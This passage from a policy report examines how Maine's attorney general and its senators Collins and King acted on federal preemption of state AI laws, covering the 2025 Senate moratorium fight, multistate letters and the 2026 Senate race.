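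Republican signers fell from eleven in November 2025 to one, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma, in September 2026. The drop does not show that the others were unconcerned about AI, since 15 Republican attorneys general, including Drummond, had demanded in early August that OpenAI preserve its records and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests. Some Republicans may oppose a ban on state laws without wanting the broad federal regulation that James's coalition requested.

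### The objection about fifty sets of rules

In Maine, Van Pate stressed the cost of separate state rules to small firms. Another argument against such rules is that if a company cannot afford a different product for each state, the strictest state effectively sets the rules for customers everywhere.

Colorado does not appear among the signers of the November 2025 letter. Its attorney general, Phil Weiser, wrote separately to the same congressional leaders in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*. He agreed that state action risks "a patchwork quilt of obligations" and said that Colorado's own AI law imposed unnecessary costs on businesses that use AI in areas such as hiring. But he argued that the remedy for a bad state law is to improve it, not to block every state from protecting consumers. He warned that a broad moratorium with no federal framework could give immunity to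 companies that use AI to cause harm.

Colorado later replaced that law, which supports Weiser's claim that states can fix their own mistakes, although the state was also facing lawsuits over the law.

Weiser would accept preemption under the right conditions. He favors a federal law that would set strong protections, override state law in most areas and let state attorneys general enforce the national rules. Companies would then mostly follow one standard, which largely answers the objection about conflicting rules. His position also shows that an attorney general can oppose a moratorium and still support a national standard.

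The September 2026 letter is a weaker answer to the objection. Its signers wanted federal rules without preemption, so an AI developer could have to follow federal rules and several states' rules at once. The best defense of this position is that rules for the most advanced models apply to a few large companies, not to small businesses in Maine. That defense does not apply to state laws on hiring software or customer service chatbots, which can affect firms of any size.

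Colorado also signed the September letter, even though the letter's demand on preemption is stricter than the position Weiser had taken ten months earlier. Weiser may have changed his mind or treated the demand as an opening position in negotiations with Congress. Frey's position is also unclear, because he has not said whether he would give up some state authority in return for a strong federal law.

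### Frey's role and his successor

Frey joined these efforts but did not lead them. Maine was not a lead state on any of the three letters to Congress, and Weiser's signature comes first on the FCC comments. Frey also did not sign a June 23, 2025 letter from six state attorneys general, sent about a week before the Senate voted on the moratorium. This is weak evidence that he had doubts about opposing it, because he had signed the 40-member letter five weeks earlier and most of his colleagues did not sign the June letter either.

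Frey signed all three of the later documents, as did the attorneys general of 18 other states and the District of Columbia. Democrats held the office in all 19 states, so his signatures may reflect a shared party position as much as any concern particular to Maine. They also do not show which arguments he found most persuasive, since groups of this size usually settle on wording that everyone can accept.

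Frey's use of his existing powers would be another sign of his priorities, but it is unclear whether his office has brought a case under LD 1727.

Maine's Legislature elects the attorney general, and term limits prevented Frey from seeking another term. On December 1, 2026, Democratic legislators nominated Senator Anne Carney of Cape Elizabeth over Tim Shannon, a Yarmouth lawyer (Shepherd, 2026, *Anne Carney set to be Maine's next attorney general*). The full Legislature confirmed her the next day (Andrews, 2026, *Anne Carney and Shenna Bellows confirmed as Maine AG*). Frey's signatures do not bind Carney, who must decide whether Maine joins the next letter and whether to enforce LD 1727.

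## How did Senators Collins and King act, in July 2025 and since?

Susan Collins, a Republican, and Angus King, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, voted to remove the 2025 moratorium from the Senate's budget bill. Collins also co-sponsored the amendment that removed it. Neither senator appears to have explained the vote publicly, and their views on the later preemption efforts are mostly unknown.

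### The Senate's version of the moratorium

The Senate could not easily copy the House's ban, because its Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are not mainly about the budget out of reconciliation bills. Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz of Texas led a rewrite under which states would have to observe a "temporary pause" on enforcement to stay eligible for additional federal BEAD money, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. On June 27, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, ruled that this narrower version could stay in the bill, News From The States reported.

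News reports disagreed about how much money a state would have risked by regulating AI. According to Insurance Journal, states would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund. The Spokesman-Review reported that the whole $42.5 billion BEAD program depended on compliance. The office of Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, also used the larger figure, saying in the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the bill held $42 billion "hostage."

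The wording of a later compromise, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), mostly supports the smaller figure. It added $500 million to BEAD and applied the pause only to states that received some of that new money, so a state could have kept enforcing its AI laws by turning the money down. But if a state took the money and then broke the pause, the Commerce Department could have canceled "grant funds awarded" to it. Because the clause did not limit this to the new funds, the state could also have lost some of its original BEAD grant.

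Cantwell argued that states would not really have had a choice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had to approve each state's broadband plan, and she warned that he could withhold approval until the state accepted the new money along with the moratorium. She made this case in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, which said the underlying bill had the same problem. Her fear was plausible because Lutnick had already revoked approvals for non-deployment spending, but she was predicting how he would use his powers, and the compromise did not require him to withhold approval.

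The $500 million was therefore the money directly tied to the moratorium. The $42 billion was closer to a combined worst case for all the states, if they accepted the new funds, or had to accept them, and still enforced their AI laws.

The House version would have bound Maine regardless of what the state did. Under the Senate version, if Cantwell was wrong about Lutnick, Maine could have chosen to keep LD 1727, its chatbot disclosure law, and give up its share of the new money.

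### The deal between Cruz and Blackburn

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the first Senate version would undermine state laws on consumer privacy and children's online safety. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause from ten years to five and to spell out more exemptions. Their text protected generally applicable laws and gave examples, including laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

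To qualify for the exemption, a law had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on it. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that this condition probably applied to every example on the list. It also concluded that Tennessee's own ELVIS Act, which protects performers from AI imitations of their voices, would probably fail the condition, because laws like it fall almost entirely on AI companies. Cantwell's office collected this and other criticism in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

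Cantwell's office also listed Maine's chatbot law, LD 1727, among the laws that the deal would preempt in states bound by the pause, reasoning that such laws are "only directed to AI systems." Maine could have answered, as under the House text, that LD 1727 also covers other software. The deal would have strengthened Maine's case by listing laws on unfair practices among those that states could keep. A law would still have lost this exemption if its burden was either undue or disproportionate. Maine could have argued that a short notice is not an undue burden, but a company could still have called the burden disproportionate because the law applies only to software that might pass for a person.

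The deal left out the House version's exception for criminal penalties. LD 1944, Maine's law on fake intimate images, would probably have survived anyway, because it does not single out AI and the deal's examples of exempt laws included those that protect people's likenesses, as LD 1944 does.

Cruz said the moratorium would help small businesses and the country's position in the global AI race. He told the Senate that Trump had called the deal "terrific" and that it "would have passed easily." The deal lasted only about a day. Critics included the American Civil Liberties Union, labor unions, songwriters and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. PBS reported that most Republican governors had already written to Congress opposing the moratorium.

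Blackburn abandoned the deal on June 30, saying the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." Cruz blamed "outside interests," including China and California's governor, Gavin Newsom. Some supporters of a moratorium also disliked the text. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, called it "simply not workable" in Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*.

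### The amendment to remove it

Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already filed an amendment to remove the moratorium. After the deal collapsed, Blackburn approached Cantwell about a bipartisan one, according to Cantwell's office. Blackburn, Cantwell, Collins and Markey submitted it that evening, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*. The amendment consisted of one instruction, "Strike section 40012."

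When the amendment came up on the floor, the clerk named only Blackburn and Cantwell as its proposers. But several accounts, including Inside Privacy and EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), list Collins as a sponsor. The Congressional Record shows that Amy Klobuchar, Lisa Murkowski and Andy Kim also signed on. None of these sources lists King.

Cruz withdrew the compromise, which left senators to choose between the ten-year version and no moratorium. He suggested a voice vote, which would have kept individual positions off the record, and said many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter." Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead.

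The Senate voted at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1, according to EPIC. The official roll call shows a 99–1 vote, with Collins and King in favor and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed. The Congressional Record lists the vote under June 30 because the Senate had been in session since that day.

Collins's co-sponsorship is better evidence of her position than her vote. By the time senators voted, even Cruz had given up, and a yes vote carried little political risk. The outcome was much less certain when Collins joined the amendment. Privacy Daily counted at least four Republicans publicly opposed to the moratorium on Monday night: Blackburn, Collins, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul. Those four would have formed a bare majority if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus had voted with them. By Cruz's account, Collins was also opposing a policy the president wanted.

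Collins's reasons are harder to establish. Only Cruz and Blackburn spoke about the amendment on the floor, and press accounts of the vote quote the amendment's other sponsors but not her. The 39 Maine legislators had written to her three days before she joined the amendment. They may have influenced her, but so may the Republican governors or the attorneys general. The Maine Policy Institute had urged both senators to take the other side.

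Collins could also have opposed this moratorium and still favored a national standard. In her speech, Blackburn complained that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and AI imitations of performers, while the states had acted. On that reasoning, an adequate federal law might one day replace some of the state laws. Cantwell said after the vote that Congress could now work on "a new federal framework."

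### King's vote and his earlier bill

King's vote to strike the moratorium is weaker evidence of his views than Collins's co-sponsorship is of hers, because 98 other senators voted the same way. He gave a better indication in December 2024, when he introduced a bill with Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran and Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan. His office's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024) describes it as the first bill of its kind to set up federal oversight of frontier AI.

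The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It would have required developers to test frontier models before release for extreme risks, such as help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The office would then have had 90 days to review each model's safeguards, with a presumption of approval. The bill would also have required developers to protect their models from theft and the largest data centers to report their owners and locations. Violators would have faced penalties.

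King said the country should move "carefully, warily, and thoughtfully" into a future with AI. His announcement of the bill does not mention preempting state law. Even with a preemption clause, the bill would probably have had little effect on Maine's main AI laws because it was limited to frontier models. It lapsed when that Congress ended in early January 2025.

King's sponsorship shows he wanted the federal government to oversee the most dangerous models well before the attorneys general asked for something similar in 2026. He may see this as a federal job because it concerns national security, his specialty on the Armed Services Committee. Even if he does, we don't know who he thinks should regulate a store's chatbot, or whether he thinks states should be free to add their own rules for frontier developers.

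### The votes on the whole budget bill

Collins and King both voted against the budget bill itself. The Senate split 50–50, and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie to pass it. Collins was one of three Republicans who voted no, along with Paul and Tillis. Tillis had been the only senator to vote to keep the moratorium.

The House passed the Senate's version on July 3 by 218 to 214. Every Democrat voted no, according to Inside Privacy, so both of Maine's representatives, Chellie Pingree and Jared Golden, opposed it.

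None of these four votes is useful evidence about AI preemption, because the moratorium was already out of the bill and what remained covered taxes, Medicaid, border security and much else. Tillis's two votes show that a senator's position on the moratorium could differ from his position on the bill.

### The defense bill, the executive order and the 2026 drafts

It is unclear what either senator thought of House Republicans' attempt in late 2025 to put preemption in the defense bill. King had a particular interest in that bill as a member of the Armed Services Committee, but he could have supported the rest of it regardless of his views on AI.

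On December 17, 2025, six days after Trump signed the executive order, Senator Edward Markey introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act, which would have barred the administration from carrying out the order. His office's *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Block Trump's Executive Order* (2025) lists ten co-sponsors, nine Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders. Neither Collins nor King is on the list. Senator Peter Welch's office's *Welch Joins Legislation to Block Trump's Illegal Executive Order* (2026), published three weeks later, lists the same names, although either Maine senator could have signed on after that.

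The absence of Collins and King from the list of senators backing Markey's bill is weak evidence that they supported the order. Ninety-nine senators had voted against the moratorium, but only eleven put their names to the bill. Those eleven did not include Cantwell, who had led the Democratic opposition to the moratorium, or Blackburn.

Collins may also have had a procedural reason not to sign on. Markey filed his bill as an amendment to government spending legislation, which is written by the Appropriations Committee that Collins chaired. Committee chairs often resist unrelated amendments that could lose votes for their bills. Still, she had put her name to the fight against the moratorium in June, and she did not do so at the start of this one.

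The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act were House proposals that never reached the Senate, so neither Collins nor King had to vote on them. Their views on the Senate negotiations between Cruz, John Thune and Klobuchar are unclear. A bill of that kind would combine the federal oversight King proposed in 2024 with the kind of limits on state laws that he voted to remove in 2025, so a vote on it would require him to weigh one against the other.

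### The 2026 Senate campaign

Collins ran for reelection in 2026 against Troy Jackson, a Democrat who had run for governor earlier that year. By September, both were responding to public warnings about the dangers of AI. Collins called for more federal oversight, while Jackson went further and treated AI as a worker-protection issue, according to *How Susan Collins and other Maine politicians are responding* (Kail, 2026).

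Collins's call for federal oversight leaves unclear where she stood on preemption, because she could have wanted federal rules alongside state laws or in place of them.

The candidates said more about who should make the rules when they discussed data centers. In a debate on October 13, Collins said that communities should decide whether to accept one. She also cited her support for the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill that tells state utility regulators to consider making large electricity users, such as AI data centers, pay their own costs, but leaves the decision to the states. Stanton reported in *Susan Collins vs. Troy Jackson on AI Data Centers* that Jackson wanted to ensure that "the federal government or the state of Maine" put guardrails on data centers. He had also called for a statewide moratorium on building them and criticized Governor Janet Mills for vetoing one.

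These remarks are consistent with support for state authority, especially Jackson's, since he wanted Maine to use its powers more aggressively than Mills did. But it is easier to support state authority over data centers than over chatbots or AI models. States and towns have long controlled land use and electricity rates, and even Trump told his advisers to leave most state data center laws alone in their preemption proposal. A politician could want local control over data centers and still want one national rule for the software they run.

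Jackson defeated Collins on November 3, according to *Troy Jackson beats Susan Collins, ousting Maine GOP veteran* (Stanton, 2026). She conceded that night, according to *Susan Collins concedes race to Troy Jackson in stunning political upset* (Kail, 2026). Collins was the only Maine senator who put her name to the amendment against the moratorium, and Jackson will take her seat in January 2027. His phrase "the federal government or the state of Maine" suggests that he cares more about having rules than about which government writes them, but he was talking about data centers, and he has not yet voted on a preemption bill.
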